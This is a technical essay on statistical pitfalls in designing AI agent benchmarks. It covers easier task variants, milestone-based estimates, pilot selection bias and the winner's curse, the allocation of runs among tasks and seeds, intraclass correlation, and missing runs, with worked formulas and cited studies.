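Every successful run of the hard version has to meet the shared demands, and those are all the easy version asks for. The true solve rate on the hard version therefore can't be higher than the rate on the easy one. The relationship is:

`P(hard) = P(shared demands met) × P(removed demands met, given that the shared ones are)`

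The first factor is at most the solve rate on the easy version, while the second can be anything from 0 to 1. If a model fails all 20 of 20 independent runs on the easy version, its true solve rate there is below 14% at 95% confidence, and so is its rate on the hard version. If it succeeds in all 20, its rate on the easy version is above 86% at the same confidence, but its rate on the hard version could still be zero. The successes rule out an inability to meet the shared demands as the reason for failing the hard version, but they provide no direct evidence about the demands that the designer removed.

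In the invented benchmark, models succeeded in 45% of easy runs and 2% of hard ones. If the three premises held and models met the shared demands equally often in both versions, only about 4% of the hard runs that met those demands would also have met the hard version's other demands, so success on the easy version would be weak evidence that a model could do the hard one.

The first premise fails when the easy version adds a new demand, as it does in *Cybench*. With guidance, an agent has five steps for each question and can submit only one answer. Without guidance, it has 15 steps to use as it likes. A task whose last stage takes eight steps might therefore be solvable only without guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks without guidance and six with it, so it solved at least one task only without guidance. That could be chance, since it had one attempt at each task, and it solved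 seven both ways when Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three attempts. But under such limits, failing the guided version is weak evidence that a model would fail without guidance.

Supplied material can also add a demand, because the model has to interpret it and fit its own work to it. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), which tests agents on AI research, reference solutions raised scores on two exploratory kinds of task. But some agents failed because they tried to copy the solution exactly and couldn't implement it. They might have managed a simpler approach of their own. Hints can also misdirect a model. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), hints meant to prevent known mistakes on a database task harmed models' behaviour.

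Giving a model more of the solution doesn't reliably help either. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models progressively longer pieces of worked reasoning. On 68 to 75% of the problems, a model could succeed with one amount of help and fail with more. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, but a designer can't assume the version with the most help is the easiest.

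A designer can make the premises more plausible by keeping the grader and the overall limits the same and letting the model ignore any hint. Testing both versions on a model that can sometimes solve the hard one is also worthwhile. If that model does clearly better on the hard version, at least one of the premises is false.

### Estimating success from milestones

Instead of easing a task, a designer can divide it into milestones and measure each one separately. Phuong and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 for tasks that models almost never complete. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each step, as though it had already completed the previous ones, and multiplies the resulting success rates:

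`P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2)`

For example, suppose an agent completes the three steps of a task with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 20%. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. If it attempts the whole task 20 times, it has a 67% chance of never succeeding, and the observed solve rate has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. Running each step 20 times takes roughly the same amount of work and reduces the standard error of the estimate to 1.4 points. It also shows the evaluator which steps the agent fails most often. The result is an estimate for the original task, unlike the score on an easier variant.

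In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough to check the estimates. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell within the method's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they judged only the final answer, the rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success.

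The method goes wrong because it counts only one route to the goal. If the agent in the example also had a 3% chance of finishing by a route that skips the second step, its true rate would be about 5%, but the estimate would stay at 2%. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose steps depend on each other, which should have favoured the method. They expect the problem to be worse on complex work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can fix the faults in many orders. They distrusted the method for critical decisions because underestimating a model's success on a dangerous task could lead a company to release a model that is more capable than it appears.

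The same weakness matters even more when an agent never passes a milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published evaluation in which models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Under the method's assumptions, these 40 failures imply, at 97.5% confidence, that a model completes the whole task in fewer than about one in 17,000 runs. Forty failed runs of the complete task would show only that the success rate is below 8.8%. Most of the apparent precision comes from assuming that an agent has to pass all four milestones in order.

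From the 40 failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed.

Both figures assume that no alternative route exists and that the agent is no more likely to succeed from a state it reaches by itself than from one the evaluators prepared. The milestone runs don't test either assumption. A few dozen complete runs of the hard task are a partial check, since even one success would be very unlikely if the true rate were below 1 in 17,000.

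## How chance in the pilot distorts the chosen set

A solve rate from five or ten pilot runs reflects both the task's true solve rate and luck, so a designer who keeps the tasks with high pilot rates selects for both. The luck doesn't carry over when a model attempts the tasks again, so the chosen set usually scores lower on fresh runs than it did in the pilot. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens even when nobody has made a mistake and the tasks and models haven't changed.

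The same effect is called the *winner's curse* when a designer picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. That candidate's score usually reflects some good luck, so it tends to overstate how good the candidate is. Conversely, tasks chosen because models failed them tend to look easier on fresh runs.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a designer has two variants of a task, and a model would solve either of them 40% of the time, with each run independent. The designer makes five pilot runs on each and keeps the variant with the higher solve rate. Over many such pilots, the higher of the two rates averages 52%, but the chosen variant averages 40% on fresh runs. The choice does no harm, because the variants are equally good, but reporting 52% would overstate the model's solve rate.

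The error grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of runs per variant. If every variant's true rate is 40%, the highest observed rate averages 73% with ten variants and five runs each, and 46% with two variants and 20 runs each.

Now suppose that a large pool of tasks has true solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model attempts each task once, and the designer keeps the ones it solves. The pilot solve rate on the kept tasks is 100%, because that was the condition for keeping them. Since the designer keeps a task with a probability equal to its true rate, ρ, the average true rate in the set is:

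`∫ρ² dρ / ∫ρ dρ = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3`

Fresh runs on these tasks therefore succeed 67% of the time. If a researcher made a harmless change, such as renaming some files, and compared the new runs with the pilot, the change would seem to lower the success rate by 33 points. Even a useful tool that raised the true rate from 67% to 80% would seem to cause a 20-point drop.

Chance matters much less when the designer makes a single decision about the whole set. In the invented benchmark, the gap between the hard and easy versions (2% and 45%) is about eight standard errors, so chance had almost no effect on the decision to use all ten easy versions. It matters more if the designer then drops individual easy versions that scored badly, because each score comes from only ten runs.

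### How far to expect the rate to fall

The size of the fall depends on how the true rates vary across the candidate tasks. A common model of this variation is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density at a true rate of ρ is proportional to ρ^(a − 1) × (1 − ρ)^(b − 1). The average true rate is a/(a + b). With a = b = 1, the rates are spread evenly, as in the example above. When a and b are both well below 1, most tasks have rates near 0 or 1, and when both are large, most tasks have similar rates.

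If a task succeeds k times in n pilot runs, its expected solve rate on fresh runs is:

`(a + k) / (a + b + n)`

With a = b = 1, one success in one run gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1), or 67%, as before. The formula is a weighted average of the task's pilot rate, k/n, and the average rate of all the candidates, a/(a + b). The pilot rate's weight, n/(a + b + n), approaches 1 as n grows, so with enough runs the estimate depends almost entirely on the task's own results.

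The table below shows expected success rates on fresh runs for tasks that succeeded in every pilot run. The last column uses Beta(1, 4), which describes a harder pool with an average true rate of 20%.

| Pilot result | Expected fresh rate, rates spread evenly | Expected fresh rate, harder pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 of 5 | 86% | 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 92% | 73% |
| 50 of 50 | 98% | 93% |

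The fall is larger in the harder pool because few of its tasks have a high true rate, so a perfect pilot result is more likely to be luck. This is a problem for designers who run a pilot because their tasks are too hard, since their pool is of this kind.

Success rates fall much less between the pilot and fresh runs if the selection rule keeps every task with at least one success in five runs, rather than tasks solved in a single run. With true rates spread evenly, tasks kept under the five-run rule average 60% in the pilot and 57% on fresh runs, because the rule keeps tasks with one success as well as tasks with five.

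### Evidence from agent benchmarks

Nguyen ran an unchanged coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and the results can be used to check the formula. The agent succeeded in 19.5% of its runs. The variance between runs on the same task was about a third of what it would be if every task had a true success rate of 19.5%. A Beta distribution with a = 0.10 and b = 0.41 matches both figures. Under this distribution, 84 tasks would go unsolved in all eight runs and 10 would be solved in all eight. The actual numbers were 83 and 10.

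For a task that failed all eight runs, this distribution gives an expected success rate of 0.10/8.51, or 1.2%, on new runs. Nguyen later tried two modified versions of the agent on the 83 unsolved tasks, with 664 runs in total. Ten runs (1.5%) succeeded, across seven tasks. Nguyen doesn't credit the modifications with making these tasks solvable, since an agent can easily fail eight runs of a task it occasionally solves. Most of the 83 tasks were nearly impossible for this agent, but it would have been wrong to label them all impossible.

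Under the same distribution, a task chosen after one success in one run has an expected success rate of 73%. So a set chosen this way would fall by 27 points from its pilot score of 100%, even though most tasks in the pool are almost always or almost never solved. For tasks solved in all of eight pilot runs, the expected fall is 5 points.

The web-agent study *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* sorted tasks into easy, medium and hard by whether its five models always, sometimes or never solved them. Its sensitivity analysis shows how the groups changed as the number of runs per model rose from one to five. The hard group fell from 188 tasks to 158 and the easy group from 38 to 14, while the medium group grew from 149 to 209. (The one-run figures add up to 375 rather than 381, so they may contain a small error.)

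The easy group lost nearly two thirds of its tasks, compared with 16% of the hard group. One reason is that long streaks of success are rare even on fairly easy tasks. If every model solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of five successes in five runs is 59%, but the chance of 25 in 25 is only 7%. A designer who used one run per model to find tasks that models solve reliably would have chosen many that they don't. The hard group was still shrinking as runs were added, so a sixth round would probably remove some of the 158 tasks.

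This matters for the study's main claim, which attributes every success on the 158 hard tasks to written plans because agents without plans had failed all 25 attempts. But a task that those agents could solve 2% of the time has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 25 attempts. The tests of static plans alone included 180 attempts per task, five for each of 36 combinations of plan format and models. Even if the plans make no difference, that task has a 97% chance of being solved at least once in 180 attempts. So the finding that planning agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once doesn't show that planning made all 45 possible.

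Individual combinations solved between 4 and 17 of the hard tasks in five runs. Each extra round of runs without plans, one per model, had removed seven or eight tasks from the hard group on average, and the later rounds probably removed fewer. Planning may well explain the best results, but the weakest are no better than what another round without plans might have produced. The study's confidence intervals stay above zero, but they account for chance in the planning runs and not in the runs that defined the hard group. Running the agents again without plans on the same 158 tasks would have provided a fair baseline.

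Nguyen gives a smaller example of what happens when designers choose tasks that an agent has already solved. An agent built on a larger model solved 17 of 24 tasks in its original runs and 14 when it repeated them on different hardware. The designers had picked the tasks knowing the earlier results, and Nguyen notes that scores should be expected to fall on repetition after such a choice, so the lower score is no evidence that the hardware matters. Ordinary variation could also explain a difference of only three tasks.

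The winner's curse applies to agents as well as tasks. Three times, Nguyen compared modified agents with the unchanged one on 48 tasks, with two runs per task, and took the best modification forward to a larger test on new tasks. The winners' leads and their later gains were:

| Modifications compared | Winner's lead | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Five | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| Two | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
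| Two | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

Even if the modifications had made no difference, the best of five would have led by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. In later tests, two of the leads vanished. The third mostly survived but fell short of the statistical threshold set in advance. The later tests used different tasks, so some of the change may come from the tasks rather than from luck.

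Bad luck in a baseline can be just as misleading. In the comparison of five modifications, all five beat the unchanged agent, but this is weak evidence that they all helped. They were compared with the same 96 baseline runs, so a low baseline would raise all five leads. The unchanged agent succeeded in only 19 of those runs, against 21 and 20 in the other two comparisons.

### Fresh runs

The simplest remedy is to fix the set of tasks, then report results only from new runs. These give an unbiased estimate of each model's solve rate on the chosen tasks. Including even a few pilot runs brings back some of the bias. If each task in the evenly spread example had one successful pilot run and four new runs, the combined solve rate would average 73% instead of 67%.

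Fresh runs are especially important as a baseline for measuring change. Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved, then made 20 new runs per task with each agent on the original code as a baseline, and another 20 on rewritten versions. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the four models averaged 76.4% on the original code with the simpler of two scaffolds, and 1.9 points less on the rewritten code. If the baseline had been the 100% success that qualified the tasks, the measured loss would have been more than 25 points.

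Most of that difference may not be regression to the mean. Three of the four models were not used to choose the tasks and might be worse at them than Claude. The fresh runs also used two scaffolds, and for any given task at least one of them differed from the scaffold used in the run that qualified it. To isolate the part due to luck, a researcher would need Claude's rate on fresh runs with the original scaffold.

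A new run may still carry over some luck if it reuses the pilot's seeds. Suppose a robot succeeded in the pilot because the seed placed an object within easy reach. If the main experiment uses the same seed, the object will be in the same place every time. The new score will be accurate for that layout but too high for the task in general. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents take part in psychology experiments through a web browser, avoids relying on one fixed sequence of stimuli. Each model completes ten sessions per task, and in tasks with randomized stimuli, each session has its own seed and so its own sequence.

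If designers use fresh runs to make further choices, those runs become another pilot. This happens when a team sees disappointing results in its main experiment, drops the worst tasks and reports the rest. Nguyen simulated this with a rule for deciding whether a modified agent was better than the original. A modification with no effect passed in under 2% of simulations. When the experimenter dropped the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, such a modification passed in 32% of simulations with a panel of 72 tasks and 41% with a panel of 200, so the larger panel gave no protection.

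The chosen set remains easier than the pool it came from, however many fresh runs the designer makes. In the evenly spread example, the pilot rate is 100%, the fresh rate is 67%, and the average over all the original tasks is 50%. Fresh runs remove the 33 points that come from luck, but not the other 17, which come from keeping an easier mix of tasks.

### When fresh runs are too expensive

A designer who can't do new runs can split the existing ones, using some to choose and the rest to measure. With ten runs on each of two variants, for example, the designer could use five from each to decide which variant to keep, and the other five from that variant to score it. If both variants have a true rate of 40%, the chosen variant's score will average 40%. But both the choice and the score then rest on fewer runs, and the designer has to split the runs without looking at the results. A fault that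 affected the whole pilot, such as a slow server, will still affect both halves.

Pilot runs from several models can also be split by model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines how a model's reliability varies with task difficulty, and calculates difficulty for each model from the other models' runs only. Otherwise a lucky success would make both the task look easier and the model look more reliable. A designer could likewise choose tasks using some of the models and keep the remaining models' pilot runs as valid measurements. But if the designer left out each model in turn, the chosen tasks might differ between models, and the models' scores wouldn't be directly comparable.

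Another option is to keep all the pilot runs and shrink the estimates with the Beta formula. The designer has to estimate a and b from all the candidate tasks, including the rejected ones, because the chosen tasks alone would make the pool look too easy. A designer who has thrown away the records of rejected tasks therefore can't make this correction properly.

Shrinking can also go wrong if the true rates don't follow a Beta distribution. Suppose half the candidate tasks are broken and never succeed, while the other half have a true rate of 40%. A Beta distribution with the same average and spread has a = 0.6 and b = 2.4. For a task with four successes in five runs, it gives an expected success rate of 58% on fresh runs. The correct rate is 40%, because a broken task would have no successes.

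Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a more elaborate correction called SIREN for a closely related problem. Developers often try many prompts or program settings on benchmark questions and report the score of the best one, which suffers from the winner's curse. SIREN estimates how well the process of choosing would do on new questions:

1. The developer finishes the search and fixes a shortlist of candidate prompts or settings.
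2. The developer takes a separate pool of questions and divides it into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Each candidate answers the scoring questions, and its score s becomes a weight proportional to exp(s/τ). A smaller τ gives more of the weight to the best candidate.
4. The candidates' scores on the held-out questions are averaged using those weights, so no answer counts towards both the choice and the result.
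5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 with different divisions of the pool and averages the results.
6. To calculate a confidence interval, the developer gives the questions random weights many times and sees how much the estimate would move. The calculation includes each question's effect on the choice as well as on the held-out score.

The last step doesn't require repeating the search, which would often be the most expensive part. In simulations and in tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, Zhang and colleagues found that reporting the winner's score could overstate its performance and change the verdict on whether a tuned system was better than the default.

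The estimate weights candidates by their scores, which is a softer choice than most developers make. The main experiments used τ = 1, which gives two candidates that score 60% and 40% weights of about 55% and 45%, so the result is close to a plain average. A developer who plans to use only the better candidate may want a different estimate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two targets can differ. Their guarantees also assume a large pool of questions and weights that change smoothly with the scores, so a rule that takes the highest score needs either smoothing or a further assumption about the gap between candidates.

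SIREN corrects for the choice of prompts or settings, but a benchmark designer chooses tasks, so applying it to a pilot would take more work. The designer could borrow its repeated splits by choosing each variant on one part of its runs, measuring it on the rest, and averaging over many splits. But a pilot may have only five or ten runs per variant, and most selection rules have a sharp cut-off, so SIREN's guarantees wouldn't hold. Different splits would also often choose different variants, so the average would describe the selection procedure rather than any one set of tasks.

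## How a fixed number of runs is divided among models, tasks and seeds

Once the tasks are settled, the designer decides how to divide the runs of the main experiment. With 100 runs per model, for example, each model could attempt 20 tasks five times or 100 tasks once, and the precision of the scores can differ a great deal between the two plans. In a fixed design, every model gets the same number of runs on the same tasks. The designer sets these numbers in advance, so nobody can keep adding runs until a result looks good.

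### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model attempts every task the same number of times. Mahmud and colleagues used this design in their study of rewritten code. Eight agents (four models, each in two scaffolds) made 40 runs on each of 54 tasks, for a total of 17,280 runs. Twenty of the 40 runs used the original code, and the other 20 each used a different rewritten version. Every run started in a fresh, isolated environment, so nothing carried over from one run to the next.

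Crossing, or running every model on the same tasks, is most useful for comparing models, because much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out. Suppose two models' true solve rates vary across tasks with a variance of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.8, and repeated runs on the same task have an average variance of 0.15. If both models attempt the same 20 tasks five times each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. If each model instead gets its own 20 random tasks, the standard error is 11.4 points, because one model may get easier tasks.

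Mahmud and colleagues give every agent the same 54 tasks but not the same rewritten versions of them. Each agent's experiment generates its own versions, and the model under test picks the keywords for some of the misleading code that the program inserts. Part of the difference between two agents' losses may therefore come from the rewrites they happened to get.

### What a seed fixes

Mahmud and colleagues didn't fix a seed. The program that rewrites the code randomly chooses which changes to make and where, and the four models' outputs are also random because they all ran at temperature 1.0. They argue that a seed would fix which 20 versions the program produced, but not what an agent did with them. To replicate the study, a researcher should draw 20 new versions per task and check whether the same effects appear. This makes sense because their claim is about rewritten code in general,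 not about 20 particular rewrites.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used the same seed for all 15 open-weight models on each of its 24 everyday, office and technical tasks. Eleven runs happened twice when work moved between rented machines, which allowed an unplanned check of whether the same seed reproduced the same run. In three pairs, both runs used the same machine, and their tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) were identical. The other eight pairs ran under two different graphics-driver versions, and all eight differed. In five of those, the difference changed either the score or whether the agent received a message planned as part of the experiment.

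If a designer runs a task five times with the same seed on the same machine, the runs may be identical. They would then provide only as much information as one run, even though they look like five repeats.

Lowering the temperature can also make repeated answers more consistent without making a comparison more precise. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways of directing a system that searches the web and then answers a question. When they set the temperature of the answering step to zero, the share of repeated answers that disagreed fell from 14.3% to 3.4%. But the standard error of the comparison was 2.38 points, against 2.36 at the normal temperature, because little of the uncertainty had come from the answering step.

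### The error in a mean score

Suppose a designer draws n tasks at random from a large population and makes K independent runs on each. The observed solve rate on a task varies for two reasons. First, the true solve rate ρ differs between tasks, and its variance is the *between-task variance*, σ_b². Second, the K runs on a task scatter around its true rate with a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)/K. The average of ρ(1 − ρ) over all tasks is the *within-task variance*, σ_w². The observed rate on one random task therefore has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/K, and averaging over n tasks divides this by n:

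`Var(score) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK)`

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula. The table applies it to 100 runs with an invented between-task variance of 0.10 and a within-task variance of 0.15.

| Layout | Between-task part | Within-task part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 0.0050 | 0.0015 | 8.1 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 5.0 points |
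| 20 tasks, 5 runs each, no other tasks of interest | 0 | 0.0015 | 3.9 points |

Extra runs on the same 20 tasks reduce only the within-task part. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error for the wider population would be 7.1 points. With the same variances, it could not fall below 10 points in the invented benchmark from the first section, which has only ten tasks.

A common mistake is to treat all 100 runs as independent draws from the population and calculate √(p(1 − p)/100). The two variances always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average true solve rate. That makes μ 50% here, so the formula gives a standard error of 5.0 points for every layout. This is correct for 100 tasks with one run each, too small for 20 sampled tasks with five runs each, and too large if only those 20 tasks matter. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend this formula for confidence intervals earlier in the same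 paper, without saying that it holds only for one run per task.

The standard error depends on which tasks the claim covers. If the designer claims only that a model solves about half of these 20 tasks, the error is 3.9 points. If the claim is about all tasks of this kind, the error is 8.1 points. If the 20 tasks were a random sample from a complete list of 100 and the claim were about that list, the error would be about 7.4 points.

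The confidence intervals of Mahmud and colleagues cover only the tasks they chose. In their largest result, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.7 points with the simpler scaffold on the 26 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, but three of those tasks accounted for about two thirds of the loss. The average loss on the other 23 works out to roughly 2.5 points. Another sample of 26 might contain no tasks like those three, or several, so the average loss could easily be half or double.

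A designer also can't use the 8.1-point error to generalize from a selected easy set to harder tasks. The formula assumes a random sample, and tasks that passed a pilot are at best a random sample of the tasks that would pass the same pilot.

### One run per task or several

If the total number of runs is fixed at R, then n = R/K, and the formula becomes:

`Var(score) = (K × σ_b² + σ_w²) / R`

The within-task part of the variance depends only on the total number of runs, while the between-task part grows with K, the number of runs per task. One run per task is therefore best for estimating an average whenever the tasks differ in difficulty. A run on a new task adds more information than a second run on the same task because it also samples the variation in difficulty.

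Mahmud and colleagues prove this for rewritten versions of a task, which take the place of tasks in the formula. If a task's rewrites get 20 runs in total, running 20 versions once each gives the most precise average. The average is unbiased however few runs each version gets. But when an agent fails on a version it ran only once, nobody can tell whether that version was harder or the agent was unlucky. They had good reason to accept this, since they wanted to measure the average loss, not identify the worst rewrites.

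Mustahsan and colleagues use 400 runs to illustrate the gain from testing more questions with fewer runs each. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. They call a five-to-one ratio typical, but it is higher than any they measured. At the lowest ratio in their main results, about 0.44, the standard error would still be 61% lower.

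Ning and colleagues tested the principle with real runs. Their experiment has three levels: questions, complete sequences of searches for each question, and answers written from the same search results. The variance formula gains a third term to match:

`Var = σ_Q²/Q + σ_T²/(QT) + σ_R²/(QTR)`

Q is the number of questions, T the number of search sequences per question, and R the number of answers per sequence. The comparison covers three layouts, each using about 34 million tokens. Scores are in F1 points, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

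| Questions | Search sequences per question | Answers per sequence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The layout with the most questions was the most precise for the same number of tokens, but it needed 5,435 search requests, compared with 2,128 for the layout with 174 questions. When Ning and colleagues counted fees, including discounts for text the provider had already processed, they couldn't tell which of the two layouts gave more precision per dollar.

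New tasks also cost money to write and check, which the argument for one run per task ignores. Suppose preparing a task costs as much as c runs, and M models will share it. Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives:

`best K = √((c/M) × σ_w²/σ_b²)`

With the variances above, if each task costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per task is about nine when testing one model, or three per model when testing eight. Repeated runs therefore make more sense when tasks are expensive and few models will be tested on them. They are also the only way to use a larger budget once no more tasks are available, which happens sooner if a pilot has eliminated most of the candidates.

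Estimating how often a model solves a particular task requires repeated runs, and even 20 give only a rough answer. For each of 432 pairs of task and agent, Mahmud and colleagues compared 20 runs on the original code with 20 on rewritten code. Only changes in success rate of about 25 percentage points or more could be distinguished from chance, and 14 pairs showed one. Even if an agent succeeded in all 40 runs, the 95% interval for the change extended about 16 points either side of zero.

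Choosing between variants in a pilot may take several runs of each, even if the main experiment will make only one run per task.

Repeats are also necessary for measuring reliability. If a model succeeds in half of its runs, it might always solve the same half of the tasks, or it might solve every task half the time. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, a benchmark of agents that book car rides, had 24 models attempt 58 tasks three times each, for 4,176 runs. They report both the share of tasks a model solved at least once and the share it solved all three times. For a task with a true solve rate of ρ and independent runs, the expected gap between these measures is:

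`1 − (1 − ρ)³ − ρ³ = 3ρ(1 − ρ)`

Averaged over tasks, this gap is three times the within-task variance. Han and colleagues found the largest gaps, 33 to 39 percentage points, among models with middling success rates, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.11 to 0.13. With a single run per task, the expected average success rate would have been the same, but the gap could not have been measured.

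Some of this variation comes from models other than the agents. GPT-4.1 played the customer in every conversation, and three other models judged whether each run had succeeded. Even at temperature zero, a judge's three passes over the same run disagreed in 2 to 3% of cases. To reduce this noise, Han and colleagues took a majority vote over each judge's passes, and then over the three judges.

### Intraclass correlation

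The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

`ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)`

The ICC is 0 if every task has the same true solve rate and 1 if a model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. In the example with variances of 0.10 and 0.15, it is 0.40. The higher the ICC, the less repeating a task helps.

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the ICC next to accuracy as a sign of how consistent an agent is. They ran models from 2025 up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. With web search, GPT-4o scored 6.6% on the hardest GAIA questions, with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 62.3% on the easiest, with an ICC of 0.77.

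GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest questions was low because it nearly always failed, so there was little difference between questions. It was not more erratic than GPT-5. Its within-task variance on those questions, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.043, slightly less than GPT-5's 0.054 on the easiest. On FRAMES, the ICC does point to a real difference in consistency. GPT-5 had a lower ICC than GPT-4o with web search (0.50 against 0.74), and its within-task variance was also higher, at about 0.089 against 0.063.

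Choosing tasks by solve rate can change the ICC even when the agent stays the same. If true solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the ICC is 0.33. If the designer keeps only tasks with true rates between 30 and 70%, it falls to 0.05. A real pilot would lower it less, because some tasks outside that range would pass by chance. Someone who saw only the 0.05 might think the agent had become unpredictable.

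Choosing tasks from the narrow band also makes it less important how the runs are split between tasks and repeats. With five runs on each of 20 tasks, the standard error is 7.6 points if the tasks come from the full range and 5.5 if they come from the band. With one run on each of 100 tasks, it is 5.0 points in both cases. But the smaller error applies only to estimates for a population of medium tasks. If the designer cares only about the 20 chosen tasks, the standard error is 4.1 points for tasks from the full range and 4.9 for tasks from the band, because runs vary most on tasks with success rates near 50%.

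The ICC is unreliable when estimated from only a few runs per task. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the between-task variance from observed solve rates, which vary partly by chance, so with few runs the tasks look more different than they are. Subtracting σ_w²/K from the variance of the observed rates removes this bias, but not the random error. Ning and colleagues found that on 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to questions dropped from 69.5% to 31.6% when they used five search sequences per question instead of two. Variances estimated from a small pilot are therefore rough guesses when used to plan the main experiment.

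### Layouts with no repeats or unequal repeats

*AGIBenchmark* uses its runs to cover different conditions. Each of its 15 models attempts all 24 tasks once with the final information and once with outdated information that is later corrected. For 12 of the tasks, each model also does two runs in which the system gives an unclear reply to an action, one where the action has worked and one where it hasn't. Each model therefore has 72 runs, for a total of 1,080. Because no model repeats a task under the same conditions, the benchmark can't be used to estimate run-to-run variation, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

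This makes changes on individual tasks hard to interpret. Across 360 pairs of model and task, 52 results changed from success to failure after the correction, and 20 changed from failure to success. Two runs under identical conditions would also differ with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is twice the within-task variance. If that variance were 0.10, chance alone would produce about 72 changes, 36 in each direction. A 52 to 20 split would then be unlikely, so the correction probably made the tasks harder overall. But some of the 52 failures would probably have happened without it, and there is no way to tell which.

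In *JustRUA*, a study of GPT-6 Astra controlling a simulated robot, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave more runs to the tasks whose scores varied most. The full benchmark, with 42 tasks and 50 runs of each, was too expensive to repeat for every design they wanted to test. They first ran a pilot of eight rounds at each of two levels of reasoning effort, with a new layout of every task in each round. They then assigned four layouts to each task where partial success earned at most 50 points out of 100 and the pilot runs included both successes and failures. Twenty-three tasks met both conditions, and the other 19 got one layout each, for a total of 23 × 4 + 19 = 111 runs per design.

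The 23 tasks accounted for about 95% of the variance in the overall score, so dividing their contribution by four removes most of it. One run on every task gives a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The uneven split should give 4.8 × √(0.95/4 + 0.05), or 2.6 points, which matches the figure Wang and colleagues obtained by resampling their pilot. Four runs on every task would take 168 runs and give 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues average each task's layouts before combining tasks, so tasks with more runs don't carry extra weight in the score.

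The 2.6-point benefit may be slightly overstated, because the same eight rounds were used to choose the variable tasks and to measure the benefit. The variable tasks might also be different for a robot controller with different strengths. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their set may not rank every new design the way the full benchmark would.

Every round used seed 0, so the planned change between rounds was the layout. Overall scores at low and medium effort rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.84, which suggests that some sets of layouts were easier. At medium effort, the first round scored 42.4, while the average over all eight rounds was 35.9. Wang and colleagues therefore tested every design on the same layouts. This makes the comparisons fairer, but scores can still be too high if the layouts are easy.

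### How missing runs select tasks again

A balanced plan can produce unbalanced results because some runs crash or never finish. If the designer then drops every task with missing runs, they are selecting tasks a second time, on grounds unrelated to the pilot.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied how coding agents go wrong in command-line work. They planned to have 21 combinations of model and scaffold each attempt 240 tasks, for 5,040 runs in total. They obtained 3,843 completed runs, partly by reusing published ones. To compare the agents fairly, they kept only the 89 tasks for which they counted all 21 runs as available. Of those 1,869 runs, 75 had failed to execute, which left 1,794. They therefore discarded 151 tasks and 2,049 completed runs.

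Zhao and colleagues were missing about 4% of the planned runs for the tasks they kept and 35% for those they dropped. If the gaps had been spread randomly across tasks, a typical task would have lost five of its 21 runs, and almost none would have had a complete set. The gaps must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute them mainly to infrastructure and test software problems, but also mention timeouts. Timeouts are more likely on long tasks, so dropping incomplete tasks could unintentionally make a benchmark easier.

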